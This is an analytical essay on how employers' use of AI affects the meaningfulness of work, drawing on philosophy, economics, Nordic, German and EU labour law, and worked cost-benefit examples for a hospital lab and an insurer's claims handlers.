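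Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, apply such ideas to the ways employers use AI. AI can replace some of a person's tasks, leave the person tending the machine, or amplify the person's skills, and each affects meaning differently. *Employers have a duty of beneficence to design for meaningful work* argues that employers who introduce AI owe it to their staff to design for meaningful work, because they have a duty to do good to others (beneficence). It supports this duty with three major ethical theories, including Kantian ethics and consequentialism, so the conclusion doesn't depend on accepting any one of them. But a duty to do good doesn't determine how much an employer must give up to fulfil it.

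### Neutrality and life outside work

In 1987 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined an economy of democratic, worker-run firms that operated efficiently and shared their benefits fairly, and argued that the state should not intervene further to make work more meaningful. In his view, people reasonably want many things from work, so a state that promotes meaning favours those who want meaning. If it taxed everybody to subsidise interesting jobs, someone who preferred a dull job with better pay would be paying for other people's fulfilment.

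Arneson (2009) later argued against this answer in *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited*. He considers people who have come to need meaningful work even though they have lived prudently and responsibly. They did not behave badly or take a gamble that failed. If a society owes its members a fair share of good lives, it owes these people something, and a chance to do meaningful work may be the most effective way to provide it.

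Gheaus and Herzog add that labour markets already favour people who care mainly about money. They concede that this doesn't fully answer the objection, because neutrality concerns the reasons for a rule, not who benefits from it. They therefore give up strict neutrality and assume that the goods of work make people's lives better, at least if people want them.

The objection is weaker against an employer than against a state. A charity that lets its writers keep writing the main argument of each application themselves isn't using public power to impose a view of the good life. If it relies on the writers' own judgements of what is meaningful, it takes no more of a position on that question than an employer who considers their commutes.

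Neutral theories also assume that people have a real choice of jobs. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, finds this assumption in both the liberal John Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick, who pictured workers giving up some wages for more meaning or the reverse. Susskind worries that AI will leave too few jobs for such choices. Too little variety among jobs would have much the same effect. If every charity adopts the same assistant, a writer who would take a pay cut to keep drafting may not find a job that allows it.

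A different objection is that people should look for meaning outside their jobs. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns imagine a world in which machines do most paid and unpaid work and everybody has an income. They argue that people could still get four of the five benefits philosophers commonly attribute to work: income, excellence, community and meaningfulness. For example, someone could master the violin or join a club without an employer. The exception is social contribution, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. They suggest that contributing might matter less if other people needed less.

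Susskind's survey of the research gives this view some support. In a poll of adults in 17 advanced economies, only 25 percent mentioned their occupation or career when asked what gave their lives meaning, although work was among the three most common answers in 12 of the countries. Attitudes to work also change over time. Ancient Thebes is said to have barred people from public office until they had kept out of trade for ten years. Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give people meaning but isn't necessary for it.

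But Althorpe and Finneron-Burns set aside the present and the near future, when most people will still have jobs. Telling the grant writer to take up the violin is poor advice if the job still takes 40 hours a week and leaves the writer exhausted, but better advice if AI has shortened the week. Stevenson notes that annual working hours have fallen since 1970 in several rich countries, including France, Germany and Japan. If an employer turned the time saved by AI into a four-day week, workers' lives might improve even if the job became less meaningful, and an employer who looked only at the job's meaning would miss that benefit.

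The first premise therefore holds for many workers under present conditions, but not for everyone and not permanently. If work is only a means to a good life, employers should count meaning for what it adds to people's lives, and stop counting it where shorter hours or better pay would add more.

### How well employers can predict the effect

AI has no predictable overall effect on the meaningfulness of work. National surveys find average differences near zero, and the same route-planning app can free a new driver and frustrate an experienced one. The effects of particular choices about how to use AI are easier to predict. The evidence suggests that meaning, or the autonomy that supports it, will usually suffer if an employer has staff approve finished drafts, lets a competent system keep taking the initiative, or has software dictate the pace and method of work. If AI removes an obstacle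 between a doctor and a patient, the doctor will usually welcome it. The direction of these effects is moderately well supported, but their size after a year in a real job is mostly unknown.

*The impacts of generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026) argues that gains and losses in different aspects of a job may reinforce or compensate for one another. A designer who loses some craft but can now carry a project through alone might find the work more or less meaningful overall. Adding up effects from separate studies could therefore easily give the wrong total.

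An AI product itself may reveal little about how it will affect workers. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare two apps they consider technically similar. Empowerment Companion, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, guides cleaners through their work, for example by suggesting how to remove a grease stain. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to intention, since the first app's developers want to support workers' autonomy and Amazon apparently wants central control. But Empowerment Companion also uses a camera to check that cleaners have finished, and Acemoglu and colleagues can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use it as Amazon uses Flex. A buyer can predict the app's effect on cleaners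 only by deciding who will see the camera's results and what they may do with them.

This is enough to support a limited form of the second premise. Employers routinely buy software based on uncertain forecasts of how much time it will save, and a forecast of how it will affect the meaningfulness of work need not meet a higher standard. But that forecast does need to address a specific use of the software in a specific job.

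### Losses that employers don't pay for

There are fairly strong reasons to expect employers to neglect part of the loss. Employers don't have to make up for all of it if workers can't easily leave, if other applicants care less about meaning, or if every competitor adopts the same tool. Gheaus and Herzog point out that leaving is hardest for people with a family to support, a home to pay for and ties to a community, and that the worst-paid jobs are often also the least attractive in other ways. Direct evidence is much weaker, because nobody has measured how both meaning and pay change when employers introduce AI.

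Employers bear some of the loss when work becomes less meaningful, through resignations and careless work. Monitoring software may reduce their share of it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers who can enforce effort through surveillance have less need to win it with generosity, goodwill or a shared mission. A call centre that once motivated its agents by making the job worthwhile could instead track their keyboard activity. The business case for meaning would then be weakest in the most closely monitored jobs, where workers may already find the least meaning.

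A government that wanted to correct this would need to show that markets fail in a way it can fix. Economists have debated that question in 2026, though mostly in relation to wages.

### The dispute over pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first lets untrained people maintain a plane by following instructions, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also helps beginners compete with them. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. The paper distinguishes five types of technology and considers only the type that creates new expert tasks, as the third tool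 does, clearly good for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets supply too little AI that complements workers rather than replacing them. Managers may automate to weaken a union or, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, to capture workers' rents (the part of their pay above what they could earn elsewhere). Developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and many AI researchers see their field's highest goal as building machines that outdo people at everything. Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy in response, including equal tax treatment of labour and equipment, funding for AI in health care and education, and more say for workers.

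Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that the definition is self-contradictory. Expertise earns a premium partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability also makes that ability less valuable. Teaching everyone to read ended the advantage of the few who could, yet nobody calls schools bad for workers. Gans also asks what the market is mispricing. In the case of fossil fuels, the market mispriced pollution, but Gans sees no clear connection between any such failure and the nine policies.

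AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) raises the same question and also argues that officials know too little to pick the right technologies. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. AEI expects AI to raise productivity and, eventually, wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues name a specific market failure, automating to capture rents, which can make the economy as a whole poorer. But they haven't shown how large it is. They acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. In the working-paper version, they write only that such failures "may lead to underinvestment". AEI's confidence about wages isn't fully justified either, because productivity can rise without raising the pay of the people whose skills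 AI replaces.

Neither Acemoglu and colleagues nor their critics count the meaning of work in their analysis. In an endnote, Acemoglu and colleagues say they are discussing only the market value of expertise, not its "intrinsic, spiritual, or ethical value". They object to surveillance and lost autonomy, but they classify technologies by productivity, the value of expertise and labour's share of income. Among the critics, Gans writes about income and wealth, and AEI writes about jobs and wages.

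The question matters because a tool can raise wages while making work less meaningful. A new job monitoring an AI system for rare faults could require expertise and pay well but be very dull. Conversely, a tool that lets care assistants do some of a nurse's work might hold down nurses' pay while making the assistants' work far more worthwhile. Even when wages and meaning rise or fall together, it can be unclear which one workers are defending. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and attribute the difference to AI's threat to the value of the writers' expertise. The writers may also have wanted to keep writing the scripts themselves.

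In Gans's own model of replaceable workers, the market may misprice the meaning that a capable machine takes from other people's work. But this doesn't justify telling employers to refuse the machine, since leaving it unused can do more harm than using it. If the loss of meaning is large enough to matter, a remedy would have to apply to developers before they build the machine, when hardly anyone can predict its effects.

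The more ordinary failures, such as workers' inability to leave, give employers and governments a better reason to act. They support the third premise for many jobs. They aren't evidence that governments could pick the right technologies, so they are a better argument for changing how employers decide than for having governments make the choice.

### Costs to customers and patients

Protecting meaning can harm people outside the workplace. Suppose a law firm can use AI to write wills for $300 instead of $500. Its 1,000 clients save $200,000 a year, and some people who could never afford a will can now get one. If its ten lawyers each lose meaning they value at $5,000, their total loss is $50,000. That loss should count, but it shouldn't stop the firm from using AI.

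The choice is even clearer when lives are at stake. Suppose a hospital laboratory has ten technicians who examine tissue samples for cancer. An AI system would find cancers they miss and save two lives a year, but the technicians would spend their days confirming its results. If the hospital values a life at $5 million and each technician would need $5,000 a year to make up for the duller job, the system would provide benefits worth $10 million a year and cause a loss of $50,000, so the hospital should adopt it.

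The hospital might instead be able to have the technicians examine each sample first and then see what the AI found. Under the table's assumptions, this costs $30,000 more in staff time and reduces each technician's loss of meaning to $1,000. The last row shows what happens if this version also saves one fewer life every ten years.

| How the laboratory uses AI | Value of lives saved | Extra staff time | Lost meaning | Net benefit per year |
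|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, technicians confirm | $10,000,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $9,950,000 |
| Technicians first, then AI | $10,000,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $9,960,000 |
| Technicians first, slightly less accurate | $9,500,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $9,460,000 |

If both versions save the same number of lives, a hospital that counts meaning will have the technicians go first, even though having the AI go first would save $30,000 of staff time. But if this makes the readings even slightly less accurate, the hospital will have the AI go first instead. A deployment that makes work dull but saves lives should therefore go ahead, and meaning should help to decide between versions that are about equally safe.

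A hospital that picks either version implicitly decides how much staff time the technicians' meaning is worth. Some people will object to valuing meaning this way, particularly if they agree with Gheaus and Herzog that money can't replace it, but something can be irreplaceable without being more important than everything else.

### Disagreement, inefficiency and false scores

Workers also disagree about what should be protected. One writer may love drafting while a colleague would gladly give it up, so reserving drafting for people would harm the colleague. New tools also affect people who don't yet do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how ride-hailing apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable but opened the work to newcomers, who now far outnumber the old drivers. An employer who asked only experienced staff about a new tool would hear about their loss but not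 from the people it might let in.

Some of the meaning people find in work depends on a problem that would be better solved. Imagine a hospital clerk who is proud of being the only one who can read the doctors' handwriting, and who has prevented several serious mistakes. Electronic prescriptions would make this skill useless. The clerk's loss is real, and the hospital should help the clerk find another useful role, but it shouldn't make patients risk getting the wrong medicine so that the clerk is still needed.

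Keeping the handwriting might not preserve the clerk's pride, which comes from protecting patients. If the clerk found out that the hospital had kept the old system for the clerk's sake, the job would feel pointless. An employer can't preserve people's feeling of being useful by giving them work they know is unnecessary. It can sometimes preserve the pleasure of a craft, though, because a programmer may enjoy solving a problem by hand while knowing that AI could do it.

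People can also find meaning in work that harms others. Gheaus and Herzog mention financial workers before the 2008 crash, some of whose work may have been socially destructive. An employer or a government can count pride in such work as a benefit to the worker and still decide that the harm to others is far greater.

Finally, managers judged on meaning scores will find ways to raise them without improving the work. They could hire people who are easily pleased, hint that complaints are disloyal, or put up posters about changing the world. Gheaus and Herzog cite the oral historian Studs Terkel on flattering job titles, such as "building engineer" for a janitor. A new title may make a janitor feel more respected, which has some value, but it could also help an employer hide that software now dictates every step of the cleaning. Managers might also use a high score to justify lower pay.

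These problems limit how employers should take meaning into account, but they don't defeat the fourth premise. They are worst when employers tie managers' rewards to a single average score or let that score override other people's interests. They are much less serious when employers use workers' accounts of their jobs to choose between otherwise similar ways of using AI.

### Three ways of counting meaning

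The most modest conclusion is that an employer should treat meaning as one benefit among others, as the laboratory did. Patients' safety, large savings for customers or higher pay for the workers themselves can then outweigh it. The four premises support this conclusion even in their limited forms. Employers who already do well by their staff would have to do little more, but many small decisions may change, such as who writes the first draft or whether a system waits to be asked. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide how much weight meaning gets, and an employer who doesn't want to change anything can always give it very little.

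A minimum standard would be harder to evade. It would rule out jobs below a certain level of meaning, however much money they saved. This is closer to what Schwartz wants, and Gheaus and Herzog think that preventing extreme cases may be more practical than measuring and distributing all the goods of work. A minimum standard would most help workers who are least able to leave their jobs, such as those who are ill, older or unqualified. It also partly avoids the objection from neutrality, because people need some ability to make their own decisions whatever kind of life they want.

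But a minimum needs the stronger first premise that work below the line does serious damage, and the evidence on AI doesn't show where such a line would be. A strict minimum could also forbid the laboratory's system if the only safe way to run it were to have people confirm results all day.

The standard is easier to defend if it applies to a person's whole job rather than to each task. If ten technicians share the confirming, each might do it for two hours and spend the rest of the day on difficult cases or training. Similarly, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog suggest sharing stigmatised work more equally, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that people should share the burdens of the care work that machines can't take over. If every remaining task were dull, rotation would not help, and shorter shifts or higher pay might be the best the hospital could offer.

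The remaining possibility is to let workers decide. *Justice in Production*, a survey of liberal egalitarian arguments, treats guarantees of meaningful work and worker participation in running firms as separate reforms. Participation doesn't require anyone to define meaning, price it or score it. The writers can decide for themselves whether to keep drafting or hand it over to AI. This also fits Arneson's original view, which assumed democratic workplaces and rejected only further intervention. For Gheaus and Herzog, the difficulty of measuring the goods of work may be a reason to prefer workplace democracy or a basic income to direct regulation.

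This claim is in one respect the most demanding, because it takes power from managers instead of asking them to consider one more thing. It also has problems. Nine writers could vote to automate the part of the job the tenth values most. Workers can also misjudge a tool that is pleasant at first, as copying was in Lee and Yin's experiment. And equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. Gheaus and Herzog cite a study of an urban crisis centre whose members were strongly committed to equality but still had unequal power.

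Like employers, workers don't bear all the consequences of their decisions. If the technicians could veto the cancer system, they would keep the more interesting job while patients bore the risk. The technicians are well placed to decide who examines a sample first and how to share the dull hours, as long as every option is safe for patients.

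## How deployment decisions can take meaning into account

Some countries already require employers to consider the content of a job when they change how people work. Others give workers a say in new technology but don't protect the content of their jobs.

### Norway and Sweden

Norwegian law comes close to making meaning a welfare target. The *Working Environment Act*, published in English by the labour inspectorate Arbeidstilsynet, lists a "healthy and meaningful working situation" among its purposes. Under section 4-2, employers designing a job must emphasise self-determination, influence and professional responsibility. As far as possible, they must also give employees varied work and a chance to see how individual assignments relate to one another.

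These duties roughly match autonomy, skill variety and task identity in Hackman and Oldham's model, although task identity means completing a whole piece of work, which is more than seeing how tasks connect. Employers must also try to arrange work so that colleagues can talk to each other, which the model leaves out. Employees must take part in designing the systems that plan their work.

A Norwegian warehouse that wanted to give its pickers scanners would therefore have to involve the pickers in the design and assess beforehand whether their working conditions would still meet the Act's requirements. It could let them pack complete orders one day a week, or have the scanner show which hospital each item is for. It is less clear whether the Act would require either of these changes, because "emphasis" and "as far as possible" give employers a lot of discretion.

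The Labour Inspection Authority can order employers to comply and can fine them. Elected safety representatives must alert the Authority or a workplace committee if an employer ignores a danger to health, but dull work may not count as such a danger. There seems to be no prominent case of anyone using section 4-2 to change how an employer uses AI. In a dispute over new surveillance technology at a Norwegian telecom company, the union instead went to the Data Protection Authority, which ruled the monitoring unlawful.

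Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) similarly requires efforts to provide variety, social contact, independence and coherence between tasks. It is firmer about control, since employers must avoid or limit "closely controlled or restricted conditions of work". This rule would cover the picker's scanner whether or not it used AI. A commentary in Legislationline's edition says the Act aims to protect people from harm and also to have work bring them something positive, including job satisfaction and personal development.

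The Swedish Work Environment Authority counts work content as part of the work environment, according to its page *About the Work Environment Act*. The authority can make demands of employers and fine them, but as in Norway, there is no well-known case where it has done so because AI made a job less varied or independent.

### German works councils

In Germany, employees' power over new technology comes mainly from works councils, elected bodies that represent about 40 percent of the workforce. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer can't introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance until the council agrees or a conciliation committee settles the dispute. Since 2021 employers have also had to consult the council about plans to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess those plans.

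Councils have much less power over what a job contains. They can demand a remedy if a change places a special burden on employees and plainly contradicts established knowledge about humane work. Both conditions are hard to show for a tool that makes a job somewhat less interesting.

Labour courts have already applied these rules to AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court allowed a company to let staff use ChatGPT without the works council's consent. Staff used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it. A council's veto therefore depends on whether a tool lets the employer monitor staff, not on whether it takes over the best part of their work. If an assistant records how often people accept its suggestions, the council has grounds to negotiate and can then raise job content too. The council has no veto over an assistant that keeps no such records,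 even if it changes the job just as much.

Some companies negotiate more than the law requires. At Deutsche Telekom, management and the group works council have made several agreements on digital technology, including AI, since 2016. But HIIG's *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level* points out that AI projects are often run by people abroad who don't know the German rules. A works council may therefore hear about a tool only after a head office in another country has signed the contract.

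### European Union law

The oldest relevant EU law is the 1989 framework directive on health and safety (89/391). Article 6 requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with the aim of "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". A target of 60 items an hour is a predetermined work-rate, so the provision fits the warehouse almost exactly. Employers must also consult workers about how new technology will affect their health and safety.

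However, the directive protects health, and a job can be pointless without making anyone ill. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws and inspectors. Its provision on monotony has not led to any prominent case about AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes in *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) that EU law covers psychosocial risks, such as stress from excessive workloads, only implicitly.

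The table compares this directive with newer EU laws that affect AI at work.

| Law | Who it covers | Job content | Data, transparency and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework directive | Most employees | Less monotonous and machine-paced work, for the sake of health | Consultation on the health and safety effects of new technology |
| GDPR, the data protection law | People whose personal data an employer uses | No direct protection | Limits on the use of data and on some automated decisions |
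| AI Act | Workers affected by AI systems classed as high-risk | No direct protection | Notice before use, and human oversight |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | A ban on systems that put undue pressure on workers | Limits on data, explanations, human review and consultation |

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law (MindLounge, *Is the algorithm your boss?*, 2026). The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties for algorithms as the EU's first. A courier can now ask a person to reconsider the app's decision to suspend their account. But the directive doesn't give couriers the right to choose their routes, and it doesn't cover the much larger number of people who work for ordinary employers.

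The AI Act applies to ordinary employers but not to much of the software they use. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, notes that most of the tools in the OECD's survey of managers aren't AI. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Even if the picker's employer handles every scan lawfully and has a person review each warning, the picker's day may be as dull as before.

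The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers for a second time from July to 28 September 2026. According to *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it plans to make automated decisions at work more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

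The European Parliament wants rules that address job content more directly. Its resolution of December 2025, summarised in *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), called for a directive on algorithmic management to protect workers' autonomy as well as their data. In October 2026 members voted by 413 to 210 for binding rules on psychosocial risks. Williams Jimenez (2026) argues in *Parliament Has Spoken* that employers should have to assess autonomy and role clarity and act on what they find. This requirement would cover a developer who no longer knows what their job is after AI agents take over the coding, even if nobody monitors the developer.

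Employers are wary of such rules. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents them in Brussels, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness.

Law may already affect how employers use software. In the OECD survey, 67 percent of American firms used it to sanction workers, compared with 4 percent in the European countries. Stan attributes the gap to the law, but stronger unions or different management habits could also explain it. The comparison also concerns punishment, which is easier to prohibit than boring work.

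### The OECD's consultation experiment

Laws that require consultation are based on the assumption that it leads to better designs. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this for the OECD with a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers tried a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers could change its settings, which affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should be designed.

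They agreed on designs that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better. This suggests that software vendors' standard settings are not always best, even for the employer. In the warehouse, for example, pickers might accept the scanner's route if they could pause the clock while helping a colleague, and the warehouse might lose very little speed.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Milanez claims only that the participants judged the agreed designs to have these effects. Nobody tested that judgment by running the designs in a factory for a year. Managers may also compromise more readily over a simulation than over a system that determines their bonuses.

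All three firms were in Germany, where managers are used to negotiating with works councils that can block some technology. The same conversation might go differently at a company whose managers can ignore the result. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. The experiment was also about job quality in general, so it can't show that the agreed designs made work feel more worthwhile.

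### Choosing between two designs

A company choosing between designs has to compare the money each one saves with what the people using it lose. For example, an insurer might have 200 claims handlers, each earning $50,000. In design A, handlers decide each claim and explain the decision to the customer, and AI checks their work for mistakes. In design B, AI decides each claim and writes the explanation, and handlers approve them. The two designs treat customers equally well, but B saves $400,000 more a year.

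The handlers would each give up $3,000 a year to avoid B. Their total loss is 200 × $3,000 = $600,000, which exceeds the saving by $200,000, so A is better. If they would give up only $1,500, the loss is $300,000 and B is better by $100,000. The designs are equally good when the loss per handler is

$400,000 / 200 = $2,000

The three valuations are 6, 3 and 4 percent of pay. Survey estimates of what meaning is worth range across all three, so the insurer can't use published research to choose a design and has to ask its own staff.

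It should also look for a third design. Suppose that in design C, AI deals with routine claims and handlers keep the difficult ones. Design C saves $300,000 more than A, and the handlers lose a fifth as much meaning as they would under B.

| What each handler would give up to avoid B | Net benefit of B compared with A | Net benefit of C compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | −$200,000 | +$180,000 |
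| $2,000 | $0 | +$220,000 |
| $1,500 | +$100,000 | +$240,000 |

C is the best design in every row, and B is better only if handlers would give up less than $625 to avoid it. The exact value of meaning therefore matters less when there is a good compromise. An insurer that counted only its own savings would always choose B.

The savings should already account for the insurer's costs from resignations and careless work, since a tool that leads people to quit saves less than it seems to. A raise doesn't change the overall comparison. If the insurer pays each handler $1,000 more under B, each loses $2,000 instead of $3,000, but the insurer saves $200,000 less, so B is still $200,000 worse than A overall.

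The total can be positive even when some people lose. If each handler values the loss at $1,500, the insurer could pay each of them that amount and still keep $100,000. If it pays them nothing, it gains $400,000 and they lose $300,000. Anyone who thinks B is justified only because the gains are large enough to share has a reason to insist that the insurer share them.

The insurer also has to decide when to ask handlers. If they underestimated the loss by half, as people did when they guessed the result of the Lego experiment, they would say $1,500 before using B and $3,000 afterwards. The insurer would then choose the wrong design if it asked before they had used B.

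Handlers may exaggerate the bonus they would need to use design B if they know that a high figure could block it. A random draw like the one Kesternich and colleagues used for wages can discourage this. After handlers have tried both designs, the insurer asks each for the lowest monthly bonus they would accept to use B for the next three months, then draws a bonus at random. Those who asked for more than the draw use A, and the rest use B and receive the drawn bonus. Handlers might still ask for a different amount if they had to use B for the rest of their careers.

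Adding up dollars also gives more weight to people with higher pay. If staff would give up 6 percent of their pay to avoid B, those on $25,000 would offer $1,500 each and those on $50,000 would offer $3,000, so B would pass the test for the first group and fail it for the second. The lower-paid staff may be losing as much as the others. The insurer could compare shares of pay instead, or at least check whether a design passes only because the people it affects are badly paid.

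### What a pilot should measure

A pilot can show whether the handlers' jobs change as the insurer expects. The insurer would survey all the handlers before changing anything, randomly assign half to each of two designs, and survey them again after one, six and twelve months. The later surveys matter most because satisfaction may look best in the first weeks, when the relief of having less to write is new.

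| What to measure | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Hours spent on each activity, recorded for a week | Whether saved time went to customers, checking or more claims |
| Autonomy | Choice over the order, method and speed of work | Whether handlers can really reject what the AI produces |
| Ownership | How far finished decisions feel like the handler's own | Whether approval has replaced authorship |
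| Task meaning | A rating for each main activity | Which parts of the job became more or less worthwhile |
| Meaning of the whole job | How often the work feels useful and worthwhile | Whether changes in single tasks affect the job as a whole |

With the hours and task ratings, the insurer can calculate average task meaning, M, and see how much of any change comes from the new mix of tasks. If ratings have stayed the same but checking has doubled, the insurer can return some of the writing to the handlers. If handlers rate customer conversations lower than before, the insurer should find out why, perhaps by asking them whether the AI has left them only the angriest customers.

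People should rate only work they know. Ranjit and colleagues kept a task in their study only if at least three workers said they were very or extremely familiar with it. Employers piloting an AI tool can easily do the same. They should also ask workers about contact with colleagues and test how well claims handlers decide claims without AI. An outside researcher should collect the answers, because people may not tell their manager that a tool the manager chose has made their job pointless.

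Even a careful pilot of this size could miss a real loss. With 100 people in each group, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first survey lowers the detectable difference to about 0.28. The insurer shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof that a design is harmless, and should look at the range of losses consistent with the data. It should also interview people who leave during the year.

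A single satisfaction score would be simpler but could point to the wrong design. In Lee and Yin's experiment, people who copied from AI were at first more satisfied but felt that the work was less their own. Students in Hosanagar and Ahn's study spent similar amounts of time on different workflows but were not equally satisfied with them. An average can also hide a minority of handlers who have lost a lot.

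Public bodies that measure job quality keep its parts separate for similar reasons. Pape describes how Eurofound, an EU agency, measures seven dimensions with separate indices, including work intensity, social environment, and skills and discretion. BusinessEurope doubts attempts to monitor job quality across Europe, partly because it is hard to measure. That objection has some force against comparing a Finnish nurse's job with a Spanish welder's, but much less against asking the same 200 people about the same job before and after a change.

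### Who should decide

The insurer's managers know what each design costs and the handlers know how it affects their daily work, but neither group can be relied on to notice what the other knows. In a survey of German companies, works councils feared that AI would somewhat reduce employees' freedom to act and decide, while managers saw hardly any change.

Management, together with whoever represents customers' or patients' interests, could sensibly rule out designs that are unsafe or unaffordable, and staff could then negotiate over the rest. Negotiations need to start before the company signs a contract, because afterwards staff may be able to change only the settings. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover its design. The OECD also recommends consulting workers,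 but an employer can do so and still ignore their views.

Small organizations can't run a twelve-month trial for every new tool. A charity with three grant writers could let each of them try an AI assistant for a month, then talk about which tasks they want back. If one wants to hand over the drafting and two want to keep it, the charity may not need a common rule. This works only if the writers who keep drafting don't have to match the output of the one who stops.

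There is still little evidence about which arrangement works best. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *Worker voice and AI adoption* combines company records with employer surveys to study how worker representation affects whether firms adopt AI and what kind they choose. A finding that firms with works councils choose tools that expand people's skills would be a stronger argument for bargaining than agreement over a simulation.

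### Losses caused by outside developers

Developers make many decisions that affect the job before an employer sees the product. Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 developers about the traits they would give an AI system for particular tasks. Developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. If every available product is strict, an employer who wants to give workers a tolerant system cannot buy one.

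Large buyers can ask vendors for better designs. Before buying an assistant, a hospital group could require that it wait until someone asks for its advice, or that supervisors can't see how often each worker accepts that advice. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to stay responsible for software they buy, and vendors to be responsible for flawed systems. Norway already requires suppliers of machines and other work equipment to make them safe and provide instructions before delivery. Legislators could also require suppliers to tell buyers which decisions the software takes away from its users, though that would not oblige anyone to build it differently.

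When a whole occupation adopts the same tool, workers can't avoid it by changing employers, but an industry-wide agreement can protect them. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. That protects job content directly, but it took a strike by a well-organised profession with unusual bargaining power.

None of this helps if a machine makes people feel replaceable without anyone using it, as in Gans's model. A government could in theory charge the developer for the lost meaning. In the example of the hospital pharmacist, the invention destroys meaning worth $7,000 a year, and the developer can earn at most 94 − c, in thousands of dollars, from a machine that costs c to run. With a charge of 7, building the machine pays only if

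94 − c > 7, or c < 87

The hospital paid the pharmacist 87 before the invention, so the developer would build the machine only if it cost less than that. The invention does more good than harm in exactly those cases. The developer would still build a machine that costs 80, but not one that costs 90.

In practice, no tax office could work out the 7, especially before the machine exists. Charging for it afterwards could make things worse by discouraging hospitals from using the machine when the damage is already done. Much of today's AI is also general-purpose. If a chatbot built to answer all kinds of questions turns out to be good at checking prescriptions, there was no separate decision to build a prescription checker for a charge to prevent.

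Governments can more easily act against false claims about what AI can do. Rules against deceptive advertising usually protect customers, but enforcing them against such claims would also spare workers from feeling replaceable by AI that doesn't work as advertised.
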